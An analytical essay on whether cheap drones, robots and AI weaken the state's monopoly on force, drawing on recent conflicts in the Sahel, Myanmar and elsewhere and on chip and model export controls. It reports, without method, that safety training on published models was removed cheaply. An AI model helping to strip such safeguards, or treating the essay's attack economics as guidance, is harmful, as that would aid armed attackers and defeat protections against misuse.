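Friedman acknowledges that national defence is the hardest case for his view. Intercepting a missile a thousand miles from its target protects everyone there, whether or not they have paid. He valued American defence in about 1970 at roughly ten times its cost, but each household would still have gained by letting the others pay. Villages could not each defend themselves either, because an invader with nuclear weapons could destroy one and wait for the rest to surrender. If the army were the only part of the state left and no voluntary scheme could replace it, Friedman would keep paying taxes to Washington rather than Moscow because Washington's rates were lower.

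The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, also sympathetic to anarchy, likewise warned that a society without a state might be poorly prepared to resist conquest by "a command-directed one", as quoted by Econlib.

Friedman's concession applies "pending major technological change", and cheap drones might be part of such a change. A few thousand of them could make a town very dangerous to occupy, so an invader who wanted its factories intact might leave it alone. But drones would not stop a ballistic missile. Interceptors that can stop one cost millions of dollars each and depend on radars that cover whole regions, so small places would have to pool their money and agree on who gave the order to fire.

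The premise that protection can be cheap and local therefore holds well for data and money, and fairly well for burglary, where locks and cameras provide much of the protection. It holds only partly for epidemics, and it fails for invasion and for any crime where someone has to go and overpower the criminal.

### Whether citizens need robots of their own

Some people want citizens to have machines comparable to the state's as a check on the government. Friedman says that only "a populace possessing arms and willing, if necessary, to use them" can ultimately stop armed agencies from making themselves a government. If robots replace soldiers, it seems to follow that citizens should have robots instead of rifles.

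In the United States this is partly a constitutional question. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep weapons in common use for lawful purposes such as self-defence. It called these "bearable arms", which could be read as covering only weapons a person can carry. Dan Terzian argues in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013) that the Court didn't intend that limit and that the Constitution offers little basis for it. He concedes that robotic weapons aren't yet protected but sees no legal obstacle to their becoming so.

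Since 2018, federal law has banned flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission, with fines of up to $25,000. The ban keeps armed drones from coming into common use, and their rarity makes the ban easier to defend. A federal appeals court said in 2015 that it would be absurd to justify a ban by a rarity that the ban itself had caused, although it upheld the gun ban in that case. *Heller* also offers little help to people who want to match the army. The Court accepted that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks, but said this didn't change the meaning of the right. A robot that guards a house would fit that reasoning much better than a private drone fleet.

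Even if the law allowed private fleets of armed robots, they would be a poor substitute for an armed population. An uprising with rifles needs many supporters, but a single buyer could assemble a force of robots. At $1,000 each, someone with $100 million could own 100,000 armed drones, while most households would own one or none. A right to own armed robots would distribute force roughly as wealth is distributed, so the government would be checked mainly by its richest citizens.

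### Spreading intelligence instead

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, is concerned with who has intelligence rather than who has weapons. He writes in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself, however good its character. The title comes from a 1967 poem that inspired Californian hobbyists in the 1970s. They wanted small, cheap computers to replace the mainframes of companies like IBM, and their movement led to the Apple II.

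Barak concedes that AI is becoming more concentrated. More computing power makes a system more intelligent, so the best systems keep getting larger and fewer organisations can afford them. He thinks people can still choose to give up some efficiency and safety for the sake of freedom. Real dangers have been used to justify giving up too much freedom before, he says, as in the McCarthy period, when there were many Soviet spies in America. His essay is much better on why power should be spread than on how. He wants this "baked into the DNA" of the way people build and deploy AI, but he doesn't name a rule or a design that would do it.

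Barak's model is the American system of checks and balances, which divides control over the government's force without distributing the force itself. So his view, unlike Friedman's, is compatible with Weber's monopoly. Without needing a weapon, an opposition party with a good AI model could read every defence contract and find any that don't specify whom the robots obey. A defendant could likewise test the police's interpretation of a video, and a small town could look for flaws in the software that runs its waterworks.

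The distinction is weakest where an attacker mainly needs knowledge. A model that can find the flaw in the waterworks for the town can also find it for an attacker, though the town can at least repair it. The attacker's advantage is larger with a deadly virus, because a design can spread in minutes, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Under a sensible version of Barak's position, the ability to inspect and argue would therefore be shared very widely, and the ability to design pathogens would be handled much more carefully. This is hard to do with general-purpose models, because one model may have both abilities, and if its parameters are public, a user can train away its refusals.

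Giving more people access to capable AI also does not change who holds the weapons. An opposition with AI as good as the president's might prove within an hour that his order was illegal, but the soldiers or machines that received the order would still have to act on that proof by refusing to carry it out.

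## Whether cheap drones favour armed groups or the state

People who expect cheap drones to break the state's monopoly on violence assume that attacking with them costs less than stopping them. People who expect drones to strengthen it reply that a state can outspend almost any group that attacks it. The offence-defence balance is usually stated as a single ratio, which makes it hard to judge between these views. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and $6 million ought to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio need not stay the same as spending grows. In their models of a ground invasion and a cyberattack, increasing both sides' spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

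### Gaps that close as spending rises

In the invasion model, the defender has to spread out because he doesn't know where the attack will come. Suppose a front has ten places to attack, and at most 1,000 soldiers from each side can usefully fight at any one of them. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender he overcomes. If each army has 1,000 soldiers, the defender puts 100 at each place, and the attacker sends everyone to one place, loses 200 and gets 800 through. With 2,000 on each side, the attacker sends 1,000 to each of two places and gets 1,200 through in total. With 4,000 the number falls back to 800, and with 5,000 nobody gets through, because the 500 defenders at each place are enough to stop 1,000 attackers.

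France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had each spent twice as much.

Their cyberattack model works in a similar way. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws and both sides search for them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it has found and the defender has missed. If each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

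$$1-\left(1-p(1-p)\right)^{10}$$

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work does little to hinder the attacker. The defender misses very little once both sides have searched almost everywhere. The model leaves out any new flaws added during the search, so a company that keeps releasing new software may never reach the bottom row.

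Better search tools move both sides to lower rows of the table, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to help attackers at first, and defenders once it becomes good enough. If both sides use similar tools, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

A country's drone defences also have gaps of this kind, such as a radio frequency that no jammer covers or a fuel depot with no guard on the roof. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same pattern may hold for drone swarms, though probably not for missile defence.

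### A richer defender with more to defend

In the table, both sides put in equal effort, but a state usually has far more money than an armed group. If the state finds 90% of the flaws and the group finds only 10%, the group's chance drops from 61% to about 10%. If the group finds half of them and the state still finds 90%, the group's chance is 40%. A group might achieve that increase without spending much if it could copy a good search program.

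A state also has many more things to protect than its enemies do. Suppose it spends fifty times as much as a rebel group and divides the money equally between 100 army posts. If the rebels put everything they have into attacking one post, they will have twice the resources the state has there. Reinforcements could make up the difference, but a drone raid may be over in minutes, before they arrive.

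Attackers can also keep trying. If a group attacked twenty sites, each with only the 9% risk in the bottom row, at least one attack would succeed about 86% of the time. The state could improve its odds by having fewer sites. In 2019 the Nigerian army withdrew from small outposts in the north-east to a few large bases, which it called super camps. The bases were easier to defend, but insurgents could move more freely in the countryside between them.

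How much one successful attack matters depends on what the group wants. One is enough to show that the government can't protect everybody. But a group that wants to govern a town has to win there and then stay. Once it has offices and checkpoints, it has to defend them too. So drones should help a group more with making a place harder to govern than with taking it over.

### What a drone and an interceptor cost

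Russia launches Shaheds, long-range drones designed in Iran, at Ukrainian cities. In 2025 analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that each one cost about $35,000. The newest Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, according to the American army's budget. Russia could buy more than 110 Shaheds for the price of one of these missiles.

Ukraine has found a cheaper defence in small drones that chase and ram the Shaheds. One of these, the Sting, cost about $2,500 in 2025. Even if it took three Stings to bring down one Shahed, Ukraine would spend $7,500 to destroy a $35,000 weapon.

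But a Sting is expensive compared with the drones that most armed groups use. In *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation, Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report that insurgents in West Africa use drones costing a few hundred dollars each. If one costs $500, a Sting costs five times as much. In November 2026 customs officers in Burkina Faso announced that they had seized 181 smuggled drones, along with military equipment and satellite terminals. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تكنولوجيا السلاح... في قبضة «الإرهاب»* puts the whole haul at about €122,000, so on average the drones can't have been worth much more than €670 each.

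Comparing the two weapons' prices can be misleading, because a defender who fires a $4 million missile to save a $100 million power station has spent the money well, as long as enough missiles remain for the next attack. Justyna Gudzowska of The Sentry, an investigative group, told Reuters that the economics favour the attacker because a munition costing a few hundred dollars can threaten aircraft and fuel depots worth millions. That fairly describes the danger to a parked aircraft, but a group also has to pay for smugglers, workshops, pilots and the drones that miss, while a base can protect itself fairly cheaply with nets, concrete roofs and jammers.

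### Large drones against good air defences

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) studies how radars and air defences work, and concludes that today's drones will not systematically beat a country with modern air defences whose radars and missiles work together as one system. The title echoes the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 claim to Parliament that "the bomber will always get through", which radar made much less true within a few years.

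Calcara and colleagues dispute the usual argument that drones have an advantage because they are small, slow and fly low. Being small gives a drone only limited protection, because a radar's detection range depends on the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects. A drone that reflects a sixteenth as much as an aircraft is still visible at half the distance. Slow drones escape notice mainly because radars filter out slow objects, which are usually harmless, but operators can change the filter. Flying low helps a drone hide behind the horizon, but the defender can raise the radar. By the standard formula, a radar 5 metres up can detect a drone flying at 50 metres from about 38 kilometres away, and a radar on a 100-metre hill can detect it from about 70 kilometres.

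Calcara and colleagues are more cautious about the future. They argue that people often imagine better drones against today's defences, even though the defences will also have better sensors and software.

Calcara and colleagues' finding covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off. They left out small drones because they thought short range and light loads would limit them to local effects at most. The study therefore excludes nearly all the drones that armed groups use. Air defence on this scale is also very expensive. They note that the Soviet Union spent about $30 billion on surface-to-air missile launchers in the 1950s and 1960s, fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. So their result is reassuring for a state with integrated defences facing large drones, but it offers little help to a government with a few hundred isolated posts and no radar network.

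### Mosul

Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014 with gunmen in pickup trucks. It began using armed drones in large numbers only when Iraqi forces tried to retake the city in October 2016. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an American defence institute, describes an early model that the group built and loaded with explosives, which had a range of about a mile and a half. Most later drones were hobby quadcopters that the group bought through intermediaries abroad and adapted to drop grenades.

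For a few weeks these drones were a serious problem. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said that on one day about 70 were in the air and the Iraqi advance almost stopped. American fighter jets controlled the sky above Mosul but were little use against drones the size of a dinner tray. The Iraqis and their allies responded with jammers that cut the link between pilot and drone, and they attacked the workshops and the pilots. Iraq declared victory in July 2017.

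The drones slowed the battle and killed soldiers, but they didn't stop Islamic State from losing the city, which it had captured without them. A person controlled each drone remotely, so a jammer could stop it. The Iraqi government also had the support of a coalition led by the world's richest military power, so its recovery is weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

### Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, opponents of the coup took up arms. They bought Chinese-made consumer and crop-spraying drones and built others from hobby parts. At first they used the drones mostly to harass police stations and small posts.

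On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies began a joint offensive against Myanmar's army in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. They bombed hilltop posts with drones before sending in infantry, and captured more than a hundred positions within weeks. In August 2024 they took Lashio, the headquarters of one of the army's regional commands. Drones clearly helped, but the three groups also had thousands of experienced fighters and some artillery, and China, which is influential along that border, didn't stop the offensive at first. In April 2024 other opponents of the army sent about 30 drones at the capital, Naypyidaw, without infantry, and did little damage.

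The army then caught up. It created drone units, bought Chinese and Russian equipment, used jammers and began conscripting young people in 2024. It already had jets, and now its soldiers could also watch and bomb the resistance with small drones. In October 2025 it recaptured the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw. It had regained Lashio that April without a battle, after China pressured the group that held it.

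Early in this war, the resistance learned to use cheap drones before the army did, and it kept that advantage for about two years. As in Mosul, pilots flew almost all of the drones, so jamming was effective and the army could copy the resistance's methods by training its own pilots.

### Kidal and the Sahel

In Mali, an armed group has used drones to retake a town from an army that had acquired them first. Malian troops and mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group, supported by Turkish Bayraktar drones, captured Kidal, in the northern desert, from Tuareg-led separatists in November 2023. In April 2026 the separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), retook the town during a joint offensive with JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region.

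According to ČT24's *Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti*, the rebels' first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, forced Russian paramilitaries to leave their bases in Kidal. Mali's fleet of Bayraktar drones couldn't prevent this. A Bayraktar is well suited to finding a line of lorries in open desert, but it has a much harder time finding one pilot hidden in a courtyard, and it isn't designed to shoot down a quadcopter.

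The FLA had outside help. Its spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day drone course outside Mali in 2023. Its drone team, Unit 6, first used attack drones about ten months later, in a battle with Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) summarises a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA. One of them said he had helped to take Kidal. The FLA denies that Ukrainians were directly involved in its operations, and Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups. Ukraine has a motive to help, since Mali's army fights alongside Russians.

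JNIM has carried out far more drone attacks, and nobody has established that Ukrainians trained it. AGC Communication News' *SAHEL. I droni IA del Jihad* describes a way Ukrainian training may have reached it indirectly. It says that an FLA colonel defected to JNIM in mid-2024 and took part in its drone attack at Dioura in May 2025, which killed 41 soldiers. In JNIM's first recorded armed drone attack, in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two homemade bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. The group carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED that La Nouvelle Tribune cites.

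Most of these attacks are still simple. In August 2026 the United Nations experts who monitor sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State reported that JNIM used modified DJI Mavic 3 quadcopters and drones it had captured from government forces. The group usually drops a mortar shell or a grenade on its target, according to a summary of the report in La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). On 28 September 2026, JNIM used drones to open an ambush on a convoy near Niono in central Mali, and fighters on the ground then attacked. At least four Russians died. The drones made the attack easier, but JNIM still needed fighters on the ground to carry it out.

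Two groups linked to Islamic State have used drones without a government sponsor. Islamic State's Sahel branch used them for scouting early in 2026, when about 40 of its fighters attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, and destroyed two light aircraft, a fighter jet and a helicopter. In north-eastern Nigeria, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) fits bombs to commercial drones in its own workshops, according to Associated Press' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones* (2026). The article describes a report by the Institute for Security Studies, which considers ISWAP's progress more significant because no foreign state supports the group. ISWAP did get help from Islamic State, though. Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its branches in the region.

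The governments haven't caught up yet. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have bought armed Turkish drones and announced a joint force of 5,000 soldiers. The political scientist Alex Thurston, in *Half-Formed Thoughts on Air Power and Its Limitations*, argues that air strikes are sometimes mostly for show. Mali's army said one strike in early 2026 killed about fifteen people and another targeted about twenty fighters, but Thurston sees no sign that such strikes seriously weakened the groups they hit. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* likewise finds that drones haven't dramatically shifted the balance in favour of African armies.

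In November 2025, allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* described governments as still having the advantage but predicted that it would narrow. By October 2026, *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026), a study for the Africa Center, had concluded that drones gave non-state groups an advantage and that governments would need several layers of defence. Allen told ČT24 that insurgents can now hit well-guarded targets they could not reach before. That seems right for the Sahel, where aircraft were the armies' main advantage and the rebels never had an air force.

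It is unclear whether this advantage will last. Myanmar's army took about two years to recover from a similar shock, but it had more money, more soldiers and a neighbour willing to put pressure on its enemies.

### Armies in the open

Elsewhere in Africa, drones have saved governments from rebels who advanced in large columns. Dnes.bg's *Украйна не е единствената бойна организация, която оформя автономна война*, a Bulgarian version of a Foreign Affairs article, describes two examples. In 2020 forces from eastern Libya were attacking the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. Turkey had supplied it with Bayraktar drones, which helped drive the attackers back while staying just outside the range of their Russian air defences. In late 2021 rebels from Tigray came within 65 miles of Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital. Government drones struck their exposed columns, and the rebels retreated.

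In both wars the attackers had to mass their forces on open ground to reach the capital. JNIM's fighters move in small groups on motorcycles and can wait until a drone has gone. Large drones are therefore better at stopping an army from reaching the capital than at restoring a government's authority over distant villages. Small drones help insurgents attack the outposts from which a government tries to restore that authority. Where both kinds of drone are in use, a weak state might keep its main cities but lose much of the country.

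Drones may make even capitals less safe. In the autumn of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the Tigray People's Liberation Front attacked Addis Ababa with drones. In 2021 it had needed an army to threaten the city, and that army came close enough for the government to bomb it. The government responded to the 2026 attack with its own drones.

In Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, both sides have powerful suppliers. The Sudanese state created and armed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) before they turned on the army, so they are a poor example of a group that grew strong by buying cheap drones. Thurston mentions alleged shipments from the United Arab Emirates to the RSF through an airport in Somalia, which the Emirates denies, and Egyptian drone strikes on the RSF from a secret base. He also cites an Al Jazeera count of more than 1,000 drone strikes in the war by early 2026, nearly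 three quarters of them by the army.

The RSF has used drones to reach places its fighters couldn't. allAfrica's *West Africa* reports that in April 2025 the RSF sent explosive drones against army bases in Al-Qadarif, about 350 kilometres from Khartoum. In May its drones hit Port Sudan, where the government had moved during the war, but it captured neither place. Ground forces decided who held the big cities. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher that October after besieging it for about 18 months. So both sides kept up with each other in the air, and neither gained a lasting advantage from drones.

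Digi24's *Atacurile fantomă și armatele invizibile ale războiului modern*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that drones overtook ground troops as the main cause of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. It also reports that so many governments and armed groups fly drones in Somalia that victims often don't know who bombed them. People who don't know who is bombing them can't make themselves safer by obeying one side's rules.

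### Haiti's contracted drones

In Haiti the government, rather than the gangs, turned to cheap explosive drones. By early 2025 gangs controlled about 85% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, by the United Nations' estimate, and the police couldn't enter many districts. In March the prime minister's office set up a task force that began flying small explosive drones into those districts. It worked with Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater. In August Prince told Reuters that he had a ten-year agreement with Haiti, under which his company would also help collect taxes at the border.

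The drones let the government attack gang leaders in places where it had been unable to send a patrol, and by the summer human rights workers had counted hundreds of dead. But the gangs still held most of Port-au-Prince at the end of the year. To regain a district, the government would have had to station police there to do work that drones can't, such as taking statements from shopkeepers who had paid protection money, and it had too few police.

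On 20 September 2025 a drone attack on a gang leader's gathering in the Cité Soleil district killed at least eight children. People living under the gangs already had to obey them to stay safe, and now they also had to avoid being near anyone a drone might target. If they came to fear the government as much as the gangs, the government would have gained capacity but lost legitimacy.

The arrangement also differs from the suppliers' disputes in the United States, because here a foreign company helped to carry out the killing. The government kept the right to license the company. How much command it kept depends on who chose the targets, and it published very little about that. Operators flew these drones by remote control, so autonomy made no difference to the result.

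### Pilots are still the limit

People flew nearly all of the drones in all of these wars, so a training course could matter as much to the FLA as a shipment of weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) finds the same in Mexico, where cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in six months of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far.

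AGC Communication News claims that militant groups have recently used AI drones that find and attack targets without an operator. It doesn't name any such attack, so the claim is weak evidence. A group that could do this would have good reason to film it, as the FLA and JNIM film their other strikes.

Some groups instead get round jamming with fibre-optic drones, which still have a human pilot. These drones unroll a thin cable as they fly, so there is no radio signal to block. On 22 June 2025 the FLA flew them into a convoy of Malian and Russian vehicles, a little over a year after such drones first appeared in Ukraine. Lawfare also reports that in February 2025 the group used a surveillance drone that can carry 10 kilograms in an operation that brought down a Malian army helicopter.

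If armed groups did get autonomous weapons, two of the methods that worked in Mosul would fail. Jammers would have no control link to cut, and killing pilots would not stop the drones. A group with twenty trained pilots can fly about twenty attack drones at a time. Software would remove that limit, and Russell's illustration of three men with millions of drones depends on this.

The state would gain too, because a shortage of trained people is a large part of why it can't defend a hundred posts at once. If each post had a few cheap interceptors that could launch themselves at night and find their own targets, the state could leave far fewer gaps in its defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that progress in AI and robotics will in effect increase the number of weapons both sides use. In their model, this would help attackers first, and the state might gain the advantage only after it had defended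 nearly everything worth attacking. Nigeria or Mali would reach that point much later than Denmark, if at all.

### What the counts leave out

The numbers in this debate are less exact than they look because sources count different things. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites an Africa Center count of strikes by all sides, while the US military's ADF Magazine counts only insurgent attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) keep their own record for the Sahel and the Lake Chad area.

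| Count | What it covers | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Wars Journal | Drone strikes in 13 African countries | 2024 | 484 |
| ADF Magazine | Drone attacks by insurgents in Africa | 2025 | nearly 60 |
| La Nouvelle Tribune | Armed drone strikes by JNIM alone | 2025 | about 80 |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Strikes in the Sahel and Lake Chad Basin | published July 2026 | 245 |
| Corey-Boulet and colleagues | Attacks by JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | 235 |
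| ČT24 | Drone use by all sides in Africa's wars | 2026, to November | over 1,600 |

ADF's figure for all insurgent groups in Africa in 2025 is smaller than ACLED's figure for JNIM alone, probably because the two use different rules about what counts as an attack. ACLED and other monitors can record only what somebody reports. A drone that crashes in the desert may go unreported, and propaganda videos rarely show failed attacks, so the record probably makes drones look more effective than they are. Armies also have reasons to hide losses. More journalists are looking for drone attacks now than in 2023, which could explain some of the increase, though surely not most of it.

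Death counts are even harder to compare. ČT24 reports more than 9,000 victims of drone attacks in Africa in 2026. La Región reports 5,980 deaths in a year from all aircraft and drones, about 80% of them from conventional bombing. ČT24's figure may include wounded people, or wars that La Región's leaves out.

Reports also disagree about how advanced the groups' drone use is. Lyammouri and Milnes write that armed groups in the region now have fibre-optic drones and have launched a swarm of 25. The United Nations experts found neither fibre-optic drones nor swarm attacks among JNIM and the two Islamic State branches. Both could be right if the advanced drones belonged to the FLA, which the experts' finding doesn't cover. "Swarm" is also a loose word, since it could describe 25 pilots each flying a drone at the same time, which needs no special software.

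State sponsors make the evidence harder to interpret. According to War on the Rocks' *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025), more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. One of the best-known groups there, the Houthis in Yemen, has Iranian-designed drones that can fly well over a thousand kilometres. Houthi attacks show what a government can do through an armed group, but they are much weaker evidence of what a group could do with drones it bought online.

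Most of the governments in these cases were also weak before the drones arrived. Mali lost its northern half in 2012 to rebels who had no armed drones, and soldiers overthrew its government in 2020 and again in 2021. From September 2025 JNIM caused severe shortages in the capital, Bamako, largely by sending fighters to burn fuel lorries on the roads. We can't tell how much the drones added, because nobody has a comparison case in which a better-equipped group faced a stronger army, or in which JNIM fought the same campaign without drones.

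Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 is the closest there has been to a test of cheap drones against a strong state. Small drones dropped explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence, which had cost Israel about $1 billion. This left parts of the army unable to see what was happening. Gunmen then crossed in large numbers and killed about 1,200 people. Israel took around three days to regain control of its border towns. Hamas held no Israeli territory after that, and Israel went on to destroy much of Gaza.

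## Whether states can control who gets the software and the machines

An armed drone that finds its own target needs trained software, a computer to run it, motors, a battery and an explosive. If a person flies it, it also needs a radio link or a cable. A state could keep such weapons out of private hands by controlling just one of these items, if attackers couldn't make it, steal it or do without it.

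### Chips for training and chips for running

Training a leading model takes more equipment than any armed group could hide. Suppose a run needs 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that American regulators have used for the largest models. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so the run takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times 10^{14}} = 2.5\times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

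or about 8,000 years on one chip. To finish in three months, a developer would need some 32,000 chips, which would cost roughly $1 billion and use tens of megawatts of power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The United States has used this bottleneck against China since October 2022, with mixed results. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network dealing in $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including the H200. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese developers still release models only months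 behind the best American ones. The controls should work much better against a small group, which might manage to smuggle in a hundred chips but not to obtain 32,000 and the power supply to run them.

But a small group only needs to run a model that somebody else has trained. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on one such card, costing about $2,500, matched the best models from a year or less earlier. It cautioned that small models may do better on tests than in real use, so the true delay could be longer. Since late 2023 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful gaming cards to China, but ordinary American buyers don't need one. Chip controls can therefore give a state some time to prepare, perhaps a year or two, before a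 dangerous ability reaches people's homes.

### Software that nobody can recall

A gang that has one copy of a program left can replace every copy the police seize, which it can't do with rifles. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up only about 500 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Keeping a model secret also depends on everyone who has access to it. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 99.9% chance of never leaking it, the chance that nobody leaks it is only 37%. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had put its parameters online for anyone to download.

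In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the parameters of the largest closed AI models. The rule exempted models that developers had already published, which made sense because an export licence can do little about a file that is already on thousands of computers abroad. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

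Developers can't withdraw software once they have published it. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a free program that recognises objects in video. He stopped doing computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effect on privacy, but other people kept improving YOLO. The safeguards built into published models are also easy to remove. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

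A state therefore has its best chance of controlling software before the first copy gets out. After that, it can punish people for using the software but has no practical way to make it scarce again.

### Motors, batteries and magnets

Physical parts are easier to control because each drone needs its own set and because they come largely from China. By most estimates, the Chinese company DJI sells about 70% of the world's consumer drones. China makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and around nine tenths of its strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric motors. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, and three Chinese companies accounted for about four fifths of them.

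China has shown how effective export controls can be. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export some rare earths and magnets. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. In November China suspended some later, broader controls for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

A shortage of magnets that stops a car factory might not stop a drone workshop, though. An electric car contains a kilogram or two of magnets, while the motors of a small quadcopter might need 20 grams altogether, so the magnets from one car could supply 50 to 100 drones.

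China has also banned exports of civilian drones for military use since September 2024, yet JNIM still flies DJI quadcopters in the Sahel. A seller can't easily tell a wedding photographer from a militia's buyer, and either can resell the drone. Controls also encourage production elsewhere. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian-made components. A government at war can pay for domestic production of parts, but most armed groups can't, so controls on parts would probably hurt armed groups more.

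China has most of the control over the supply of motors. Governments such as Kenya's or Colombia's can search lorries and license shops, but they can't decide how many motors are shipped from Shenzhen.

### Explosives and radio

Explosives may be the most useful item for a peaceful country to control. A drone without explosives can still injure somebody or damage an aircraft engine, but it is a much weaker weapon. Since 2021, European Union law has barred members of the public from buying certain concentrated chemicals without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. American controls are patchier, and Congress let the main federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals at industrial sites lapse in July 2023.

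Determined people can get around such rules. Anders Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 and then shot 69 people, had registered a farm so that he could buy fertiliser without attracting attention. But he needed months to prepare and had to deal with suppliers, which gave the police chances to notice him. The *Technical guidelines* (2023) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, advise governments on these "upstream measures" against home-made bombs. The guidelines are non-binding, but they support a 2017 Security Council resolution on keeping weapons from terrorists. Such measures can help much less where a war has already scattered shells and grenades across the country, as in Mali.

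Controlling the radio spectrum is becoming a less effective way to stop drones. Most consumer drones use the same frequencies as home Wi-Fi, so a government can't close those frequencies without disrupting ordinary life. Since May 2025 Russia has repeatedly switched off mobile internet across whole regions, partly to stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by phone networks. The shutdowns have left residents unable to pay by card or order a taxi, and they don't affect drones that steer themselves or are controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

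### Registration and police powers

Governments have mostly regulated drones as aircraft that might hit something. The rules now also help the police work out who is flying what.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Hobby drones of 250 grams or more, and all drones used for work | Owners of drones of 250 grams or more, or with a camera, except toys | All civilian drones, under the owner's real name |
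| Remote identification | Most registered drones | Most new models above the smallest class | Yes, and since May 2026 new drones must stay locked until the owner registers |
| Who may disable drones | Federal agencies, and since December 2025 trained state and local police | Depends on each country | Police and armed forces |
| Foreign-made drones | No approval for most new models since December 2025 | No general ban | Makes most of the world's supply |

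Remote identification rules require a drone to continually transmit its identity and position, and in the American system its pilot's position too. An attacker can build a drone that transmits nothing, so the rules won't stop him. But if police see five drones near a stadium and four identify themselves, they can quickly focus on the fifth, because the other four are probably harmless.

The new police powers in the United States matter more in an attack. Until a new law in December 2025, only a few federal agencies had permission to jam dangerous drones, so a local officer who jammed one could be breaking federal law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot drones down, a few days after drone sightings closed Munich airport. But these powers are useful only where officers have jammers or interceptors, and most police stations don't have them.

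The American limits on foreign drones have a different purpose. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new foreign models because it feared spying and dependence on China. People can still fly the drones they own, and shops can still sell models the commission had already approved. A domestic terrorist could also buy an American drone instead.

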